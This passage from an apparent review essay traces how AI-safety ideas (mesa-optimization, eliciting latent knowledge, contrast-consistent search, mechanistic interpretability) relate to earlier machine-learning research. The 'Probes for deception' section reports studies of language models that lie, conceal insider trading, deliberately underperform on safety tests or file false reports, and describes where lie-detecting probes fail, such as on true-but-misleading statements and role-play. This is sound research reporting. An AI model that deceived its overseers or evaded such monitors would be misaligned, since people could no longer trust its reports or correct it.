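Hubinger and colleagues cite three of the meta-learning papers, so mesa-optimization isn't a case of rediscovery. They use Andrychowicz and colleagues' paper and *RL²* as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. They also describe the kind of research that Duan's and Wang's groups did as "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". They do not cite Schmidhuber's thesis or the 2001 paper by Hochreiter and colleagues, but Andrychowicz and colleagues discuss both.

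The safety community had been using Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "optimization daemons", but Hubinger and colleagues thought it was misleading, partly because it made the networks sound human. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", citing an article called "What is the opposite of meta?". A meta-optimizer sits above the base optimizer and has the task of producing a good one, while a mesa-optimizer sits below it and may arise in training for any task where search helps.

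Both literatures describe an outer process that produces an inner one, and the two can be very different algorithms. The literatures differ in where the inner objective comes from. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose the loss f and gave the learned optimizer the gradient of f at every step. The optimizer performed poorly on networks with an unfamiliar activation function, but it did not optimize for a different loss.

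In the reinforcement learning work, the designers supplied the reward as an input and relied on training to make the network pursue it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that a network of this kind approximates the best possible policy provided that it is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. This guarantee covers only tasks from the training distribution, where a network that pursued a proxy for reward, like the agent that searched for red things, could score just as well. Wang and colleagues' network had no such proxy to follow, so their results don't bear on this problem. The safety argument is about this mismatch between the reward and what the network pursues, which meta-learning researchers had little reason to study.

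The inner processes may also differ, because a network that learns within its activations need not search through anything. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, suggest that the activations of such agents act as belief states, summaries of what the agent has found out about its situation, and report several small experiments that support this. An agent that kept a running estimate of which slot machine is better and followed a fixed rule for using it would be a meta-learner, but hardly a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Conversely, a network that plans its moves in a puzzle by comparing possible plans would be a mesa-optimizer even if it learned nothing new while playing, so neither concept contains the other, although they overlap.

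### A gradient step in one attention layer

The clearest example of an inner optimizer comes from transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer can learn a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) shows how a single layer could do this for linear regression.

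A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens. An attention layer computes a key, a value and a query from each token. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the keys of the other tokens, uses the results as weights for their values, and adds the weighted sum to the token. Standard transformers first apply the softmax function to the weights, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The construction leaves this step out, which makes the attention "linear".

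Suppose that the input contains N example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x_q whose y is missing. A linear model predicts y = Wx, and its squared loss on the examples is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from W = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) Σ yᵢ·xᵢ

The updated model's prediction for the query is therefore

ΔW·x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x_q)

The right-hand side is a sum of values yᵢ, each weighted by the product of a key xᵢ and the query x_q, which is the kind of sum linear attention computes. In the construction, the key and query weights select the x part of a token, the value is −yᵢ, and a final multiplication scales the sum by η/N. The layer therefore writes −ΔW·x_q into the query token, and the read-out flips the sign.

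Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a step size of 0.4. Gradient descent gives

ΔW = (0.4/2) × (2×1 + 4×2) = 0.2 × 10 = 2

so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. In the attention layer, the keys 1 and 2 multiplied by the query 3 give weights of 3 and 6. The values are −2 and −4, so the weighted sum is −6 − 24 = −30. Multiplying by 0.2 gives −6, and flipping the sign gives 6.

The minus sign is useful because the same operation replaces each example's yᵢ with yᵢ − ΔW·xᵢ, the part that the model doesn't yet explain, so the next layer can take another step on what remains. Here, a step size of 0.4 happens to fit both points exactly, so nothing remains. With 0.2, the first prediction would be 3.

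A construction shows only that such weights exist, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses that training might never find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems and compared it with the construction. The two made almost the same predictions, even on inputs from a wider range than in training, where both got worse in the same way. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained and constructed weights worked as well as using either set. This is strong evidence that training had found the gradient step.

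The match with gradient descent was looser in more realistic networks. Stacks of several linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. A single softmax layer couldn't match gradient descent, but two softmax heads (attention operations that run in parallel) came much closer by cancelling some of the error.

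### "Mesa" in a narrower sense

The 2022 paper says that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", and cites Hubinger and colleagues for the idea. It also cites Schmidhuber's thesis and the 2001 paper by Hochreiter and colleagues, which connects the two lines of work. The sequel, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), has the safety term in its title.

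The 2022 models had practised on regression problems, so their training more or less forced them to learn in context. In 2023, the researchers trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each sequence came from a different randomly generated system, so memorizing one system did not help. They proposed that the network fits a linear model Φ to the part of the sequence it has seen, by reducing

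Lₜ(Φ) = Σ ½‖sₜ′₊₁ − Φ·sₜ′‖²

where sₜ′ is an earlier item, sₜ′₊₁ is the one that follows it, and the sum runs over the pairs seen so far. The first layer copied each item into the token after it, which made the pairs that the later layers needed. The prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers then fell with the length of the sequence almost exactly as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm would predict.

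Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a gradient-based learning mechanism that a network acquires in training. Its mesa-objective is Lₜ, and reducing Lₜ is a good way to reduce the training loss. This definition leaves out the danger that led Hubinger and colleagues to coin the term. A single attention layer may not meet the original definition of an optimizer, because it applies one formula and never compares candidates.

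One experiment nevertheless shows a harmless kind of inner misalignment. The researchers gave the sequence-trained transformers ordinary regression examples in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks improved with more examples, but less than they could have, because they treated every neighbouring pair as an input and its answer. They therefore also fitted x₂ as the answer to y₁, although the two were unrelated. If (1, 2) and (2, 4) arrive as the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, the middle two numbers form a false example, and the best-fitting slope drops from 2 to 14/9, or about 1.6. The inner objective was right for every training sequence but wrong for the new task. Adding a trained separator token between the examples helped considerably.

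The meaning of "mesa" then moved further from the original. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a "mesa-layer", which solves the least-squares problem exactly in one step, and *MesaNet* (2025) reports language tests of models that use such layers. Engineers build this optimizer into the network. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested hard-coded optimization as a possible way to make mesa-optimizers less likely, so "mesa" is now a jingle, one word with two different meanings.

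There is also a jangle here, because two groups used different prefixes for much the same idea. A 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues has the subtitle "Language models implicitly perform gradient descent as meta-optimizers", while the other group used "mesa". Hubinger and colleagues had introduced "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

### Do language models do this?

Regression on a few random numbers is very different from predicting ordinary text. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process", and according to the 2023 paper, more work is needed outside its controlled setting. A language model may instead complete a pattern by finding similar earlier text and copying what followed it, or it may combine several mechanisms.

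The claim about gradient descent is disputed even for regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss. In the example with two pairs, such a method would compute the slope directly as Σxy/Σx² = 10/5 = 2, without needing a well-chosen step size. This objection concerns which optimization algorithm the network learns, and it is compatible with the idea of an inner optimizer. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, since von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deeper networks improve on plain gradient descent.

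For language models trained on ordinary text, the dispute is over whether in-context learning works by gradient descent at all. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) cites both Dai and colleagues' paper and one whose title is the question of whether pretrained transformers "really learn in-context by gradient descent". The experiments on synthetic sequences can't settle this, because they show only that next-token training can produce an inner optimizer when one helps predict the data. Other solutions may work better for predicting text.

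### Plans inside networks

Hubinger and colleagues were mostly thinking of a different inner process, a search through possible plans. They expected that a network without a built-in search would have to learn something like one to play chess well. Researchers have since looked for such plans inside trained networks.

Behaviour that resembles planning is relatively weak evidence of search, for the reason the bottle cap illustrates. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports behaviour and neural activity relevant to planning and memory in agents that forage in a simulated world without an explicit model of it. This makes planning without a built-in planner more plausible, but it doesn't show that the agents run a search.

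*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist for agents that push boxes onto targets, which suggests what better evidence would look like. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, should predict what will happen several steps ahead much better than a suitable baseline. The plan should improve as the network computes for longer, and the agent should revise it when the route is blocked or a better one exists. Parts of the plan should grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Revising a plan because another is better comes closest to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it requires some comparison of alternatives.

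*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a recurrent network makes plans in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rather than only reading the plans out. In an experiment on one level, the researchers changed the network's weights so that the activations carrying a plan travelled farther without fading, and the network then solved the level. Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the network uses the plan. Earlier studies had found that chess networks look a few moves ahead and that language models anticipate later words in a poem, but they examined particular mechanisms, not the whole learned algorithm.

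These results make learned search much less speculative than it was in 2019. They provide little evidence about inner alignment, because a network that plans how to get boxes onto targets is planning for the outcome its designers rewarded. To test inner alignment directly, researchers could take a network whose search they understand this well, train it in mazes where every door is red, and then put it in mazes with blue doors and red objects to see which it plans to reach.

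## Discovering latent knowledge and probing classifiers

AI safety researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of finding out what a language model represents as true, particularly where people can't check its answers. A 2022 paper proposed a method that trains a probe without labelled examples. Natural language processing researchers had been training probes on labelled examples since 2015. They had found several ways a good score can mislead, but the 2022 paper cites none of their work.

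### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Using one takes three steps:

1. Run a trained network on examples with known labels, and store the activations h at one layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the labels from h, without changing the network.
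3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new examples.

For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes

p = σ(θ·h + b)

where θ and b are the probe's own parameters and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If h is (3, 1), θ is (2, −1) and b is 0, then p = σ(5), or about 0.99. Training a probe therefore means looking for a direction θ in the space of activations that separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples.

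Alain and Bengio put probes into ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Later layers can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, but they can make it easier to use. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as rows of digits. Both contain the same information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph.

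Language researchers used probes to test what networks had learned about grammar. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces this work to two 2015 papers on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a network. Other groups called the method "auxiliary prediction" or "diagnostic classification", so it had several names before safety researchers took it up.

### What a good score can hide

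Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained digit classifier with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the property in training.

The probe itself may also learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged 17. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

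A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on real tags, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether high accuracy on a control task, where words are given random tags, is due only to the probe. The network may be partly responsible, because its activations usually record which word it is processing, and a probe can look up the tag from that alone.

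A larger problem is that the network may not use the information a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the information. They trained a linear probe for some property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well the language model BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

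| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. In a second experiment, where BERT could not see the word it had to predict, removal lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property would affect BERT's predictions.

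### Looking for truth without labels

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in a 2021 report. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond and can predict the effects of its actions. If a thief tampers with the camera, the picture may still show the diamond even though the system's internal state contains the information that it is gone. People labeling the pictures would mark this one "safe", so a probe trained on their labels might learn to predict what people believe rather than whether the diamond is there.

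*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) turned this theoretical problem into an experiment. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), replaces labels with the logical fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS starts by turning each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both and store its activations. The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

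Suppose one activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", plus 2 if the statement is true and minus 2 if it is false. A question whose answer is yes then gives 7 after "Yes" and −7 after "No", and a question whose answer is no gives 3 and −3. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the averages are 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No". Subtracting these averages leaves 2 and −2 for the first kind of question and −2 and 2 for the second, so only the part that depends on truth remains.

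A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero.

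Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering topics such as film reviews, news, story endings and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer to which the model assigns a higher probability. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting corrected for bias towards one answer. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between wordings of the same question. An ordinary supervised probe reached 83.7%.

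The experiment closest to the safety problem put absurd answers before the question, such as that telescopes work by "eye beams". This lowered the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most models were robust to the absurd answers, and correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the drop may be due to the unusual format rather than the model imitating falsehoods.

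### Many features with zero loss

The CCS loss rewards any feature that flips between the two halves of a pair. In the table, each cell gives p⁺ and p⁻.

| What the probe responds to | Are cats mammals? | Are snakes birds? | Is Paris in France? | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The statement is true | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The statement is false | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| The last word is "Yes" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
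| "Yes" after animals, "No" after anything else | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| The question is about animals | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (always 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |

For n questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to give one statement in each pair a one and the other a zero, and all of them have zero loss. Subtracting the averages is meant to rule out the pattern in the third row. Because the pattern in the second row also has zero loss, CCS can't tell which of its two groups of statements is the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

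Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe with the lowest possible loss reproduces that division. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express the division or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments.

In the first, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting parameters, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. "Banana" doesn't flip within a pair, so on its own it would be like the fifth row of the table. A probe with low loss has to respond to a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", as in the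 fourth row.

Farquhar and colleagues next added the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompt, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the content of the review. However, the prompt said that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers, which encouraged agreement with her. They also concede that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

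A subtler experiment avoids both problems. Its prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion of the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer, so this failure was less general than the "Banana" one.

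A supervised probe worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer, but CCS had picked a more prominent feature. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, had already argued that the loss contributes little to CCS's performance. Burns and colleagues' own results support this, since taking the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most, without any logical constraint, gave 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point less than CCS.

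CCS also depends on labels in a less obvious way, because researchers have to know the answers to balance a dataset. Every dataset in the original tests had equal numbers of each answer, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that an unequal mix can prevent the method from finding the truth.

### Old failures and new ones

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both CCS and a supervised truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell, and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. A supervised probe trained on plain statements could fail when the test statements contained the word "not", which is a case of shortcut learning.

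They also argue that consistency can't single out truth, even if language models have beliefs. If a model represented how likely most people are to accept a statement, those probabilities would also add up to about 1 for a statement and its negation, but they would give the wrong answer for common misconceptions.

Earlier probing research had already established that a probe finds correlations and that its results depend on the dataset. Burns and colleagues showed that their direction predicts correct answers, but they did not test whether the model uses it by removing it, as Elazar and colleagues would have. Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorized labels does not apply directly, because CCS is trained without labels. Their control tasks test whether a probe can learn random labels when trained on them. The similar "Banana" experiment by Farquhar and colleagues tests whether a probe learns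 a random feature instead of the intended one.

This problem of choice hardly arises in ordinary probing, because the labels specify the property. Belinkov lists having to define the property in advance as a limitation, and mentions one "isolated effort" to relax it. Farquhar and colleagues found their closest precedent in research on disentangled representations, where Locatello and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the underlying factors can't be identified without supervision.

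The difficulty with Alice is newer still. "Dog" is a noun no matter who says it, but a model can better predict text by many people if it represents what each of them believes. Farquhar and colleagues expect that even more sophisticated consistency tests will fail to distinguish these representations from the model's own knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalizes clusters of activations separately to remove distractions such as "Banana", but this doesn't separate the model's knowledge from a character's.

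Safety researchers applied probing to a new target, what a model believes to be true. A linguist who probes for nouns has reliable labels and wants to know whether the network represents them. Burns and colleagues wanted to recover the answers from the network in cases where the labels might be wrong. Even perfect true-or-false labels show only what is true, which may differ from what the model believes.

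CCS is a special case of probing with a new training objective, and Burns and colleagues call it a probe. They cite the 2021 report but no research on probing classifiers. They probably knew of that research, since one of them, Dan Klein, is a well-known language researcher. The safety researcher Stephen Casper has criticized the method's name and the paper's citations. Farquhar and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio but not Hewitt and Liang, Elazar or Belinkov. They credit a 2023 forum post by Fabien Roger for their baseline, a probe with random parameters. Language researchers had used "random baseline" differently, to mean a trained probe on a network with random weights.

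Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, observe that the newer truth probes "inherit many critiques from the classic probing literature". Controls from that literature have since appeared in safety research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, explains control tasks and selectivity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to current models. Its probes predict whether an activation vector copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Vectors from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a vector's position. All 50 main probes beat control probes trained on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position.

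### Probes for deception

Most recent work has gone back to supervised probes, which are trained on labeled examples of lying. Labeling a reply as a lie requires some evidence of what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a practical rule from an existing dataset, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The rule leaves out statements that are true but misleading, and Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that aren't false.

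Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples, such as answers given under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probes' AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999 (chance is 0.5). With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still did not consider this enough for a robust defence.

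A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when its threshold allows few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, or 200 in every 10,000, it detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it detected 18.9%. The activations also came from a second model that processed the agents' transcripts, so the probe had no access to information the agents held internally but did not write down.

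Probes often perform much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on data like their training data, where honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the instructions. On a new test built the same way, the best probe scored 0.992, but on role-play, where the answers differed, the best score was 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had scored 0.964 on the role-play test, possibly because their model was larger.

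*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists cues that probes have picked up instead of deception, including negation, writing style and how probable the text is. If a cue's correlation with deception reverses, a nearly perfect probe can do worse than chance. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a problem much like the one with Alice, using 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.

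One of these failures occurs when a probe is trained only on honest answers. The true answer and the answer the model is about to give are then the same, so the probe can't distinguish them. When the model lies, the two are opposites. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only where the model complied scored near zero on deceptive answers, meaning they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive answers reached 1.000. Moving the coin in some of the CoinRun training levels helped for the same reason.

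Some evidence also suggests that part of the signal is general. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on one family of models detected deception in two others. But the prompts that asked for lies averaged 72.9 tokens and the honest ones 42.8, so the probe could have relied on prompt length. After the researchers padded the honest prompts to equal length, transfer between model families became more fragile, while transfer between languages held up better.

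Most of these tests use models that lie because a prompt tells them to. Safety researchers worry more about models that learn to lie in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to give false answers and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite. On prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, the two activation probes and a detector based on the model's output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that reads the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning.

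## Mechanistic interpretability and earlier research on language models

A probe can show that a network's activations carry some information, but not how the network computes with it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that computation. The mechanistic interpretability community grew up around AI safety and began studying language models in 2021. By then, language researchers had been studying the insides of networks for about five years. The safety researcher Stephen Casper, who posts on LessWrong as scasper, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers working on interpretability had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work. His description is much more accurate for some of their best-known ideas than for others.

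### A term from computer vision

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the split between the two communities as a historical accident. Language researchers were publishing analyses of grammar in neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the ACL conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. But the wider machine learning field still focused mostly on images. In 2020, more than three times as many ICML papers cited the vision conference CVPR as cited any of the language conferences. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer, and researchers were beginning to distrust them.

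Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency maps. He and his colleagues studied "circuits" in image classifiers, meaning small groups of connected neurons that together do something a person can describe, such as detecting curves. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider this work crucial and novel within computer vision. In 2021 the research moved to Anthropic and shifted to language models. Other people were already studying neurons, attention and probes in language models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the goals and methods of the new work directly continued this existing field.

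They do credit the newcomers with going further in some areas, such as the study of induction heads. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because one attention head finds an earlier "A" and another attends to whatever followed it. Language researchers had described predictable behaviour in single heads, but not how a pair of heads works together.

Many of the newcomers had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some safety researchers argued against publishing because they thought the findings could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know the community existed.

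Natural language processing researchers found out about mechanistic interpretability when its papers began to appear at conferences, and several complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, who had reviewed the probing literature, welcomed one 2023 paper on controlling models' representations but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work". Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe come from natural language processing themselves, so their history gives one side's account. Their most easily checked evidence is that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022.

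### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could find four uses of the word:

- The narrow technical meaning covers research that explains a network's behaviour by causal mechanisms inside it.
- The broad technical meaning covers any research on a network's internals, including its weights and activations.
- The narrow cultural meaning covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
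- The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Even within interpretability, "mechanistic" is a jingle, a single word used for different things. In their work on amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues deleted information from BERT and measured how much worse it performed. This work is mechanistic in every sense except the narrow cultural one, because they are language researchers. If a safety researcher trains a truth probe but never tests it by intervention, only the narrow technical sense excludes it.

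In his popular 2022 guide, the researcher Neel Nanda avoided a strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability and said that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the broadest use of the term partly to incentives, saying that language researchers adopted it because the newer community attracted students and grants.

Recent reviews have tried to give "mechanistic interpretability" a technical meaning again, though not the same one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for work on the mechanisms that let a network generalize. Some causality researchers want a complete causal path from input to output. The work on induction heads doesn't meet that standard because it describes only one step.

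### More features than dimensions

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in a toy model that squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

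x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose that three features share two dimensions, their directions are 120° apart, and b is zero. The dot product of any two different directions is then −½. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three read-outs are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the outputs are ½, ½ and 0, so both active features come out too small. But if each feature is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, any given pair is active together in only 0.01% of inputs, so the network can represent a third feature and rarely make this error.

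Trained networks did the same. A network that had to represent five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important when all five were always active. When each was rarely active, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

Parts of the idea of superposition are older than mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues trace the idea that representations need not line up with single neurons to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. In 1989 Simon Thorpe used the name "distributed coding" when discussing how a group of neurons can represent more things than it has neurons. The closest precedent is a 2016 paper on word embeddings by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which already used the word "superposition". They found that the vector for a word like "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its different senses, such as clothing and sport. They recovered the senses by writing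 each word's vector as a combination of a few vectors from a shared set of about 2,000.

Casper argues that work on polysemanticity and superposition largely repeats research on "disentangled" representations, which goes back to at least 2012. A disentangled representation gives each underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour, its own coordinate. Casper has a good case on polysemanticity. If two neurons store two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, so the neurons are polysemantic and the representation is entangled.

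This example involves no superposition, though. Rotating the axes by 45° separates the two features completely. With three features in two dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Disentanglement researchers usually assume a few factors that are present in every example, such as an object's size and colour. Superposition needs many features, each absent from most examples. The two literatures describe the same phenomenon under different assumptions. The toy model added an account of when training leads to superposition and what shape it takes.

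Casper thinks Olah's group knew of the disentanglement literature in 2020, when they mentioned it without a citation, so even on his account they did not rediscover disentanglement. He calls their 2022 discussion of related work much more thorough.

### Swapping activations

Activation patching tests whether some part of a network matters to a particular answer:

1. Run the network on one prompt and store the activation of the part in question.
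2. Run it on a second prompt, but overwrite that activation with the stored one.
3. Measure how much the output changes.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took this procedure from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their illness. Part of the drug's effect then passes through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a language model's output.

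In their example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio y of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional increase in y, or about 93. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they keep the word "nurse" and set only the neuron to the value it has for "man":

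indirect effect = y("nurse", neuron as for "man") / y("nurse") − 1

If the swap doubled the ratio to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues instead change the word and hold the neuron at its value for "nurse". Researchers can run the same network under as many conditions as they like, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the gender bias.

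The indirect effect is the result of an activation patch, so here two names stand for the same formal object.

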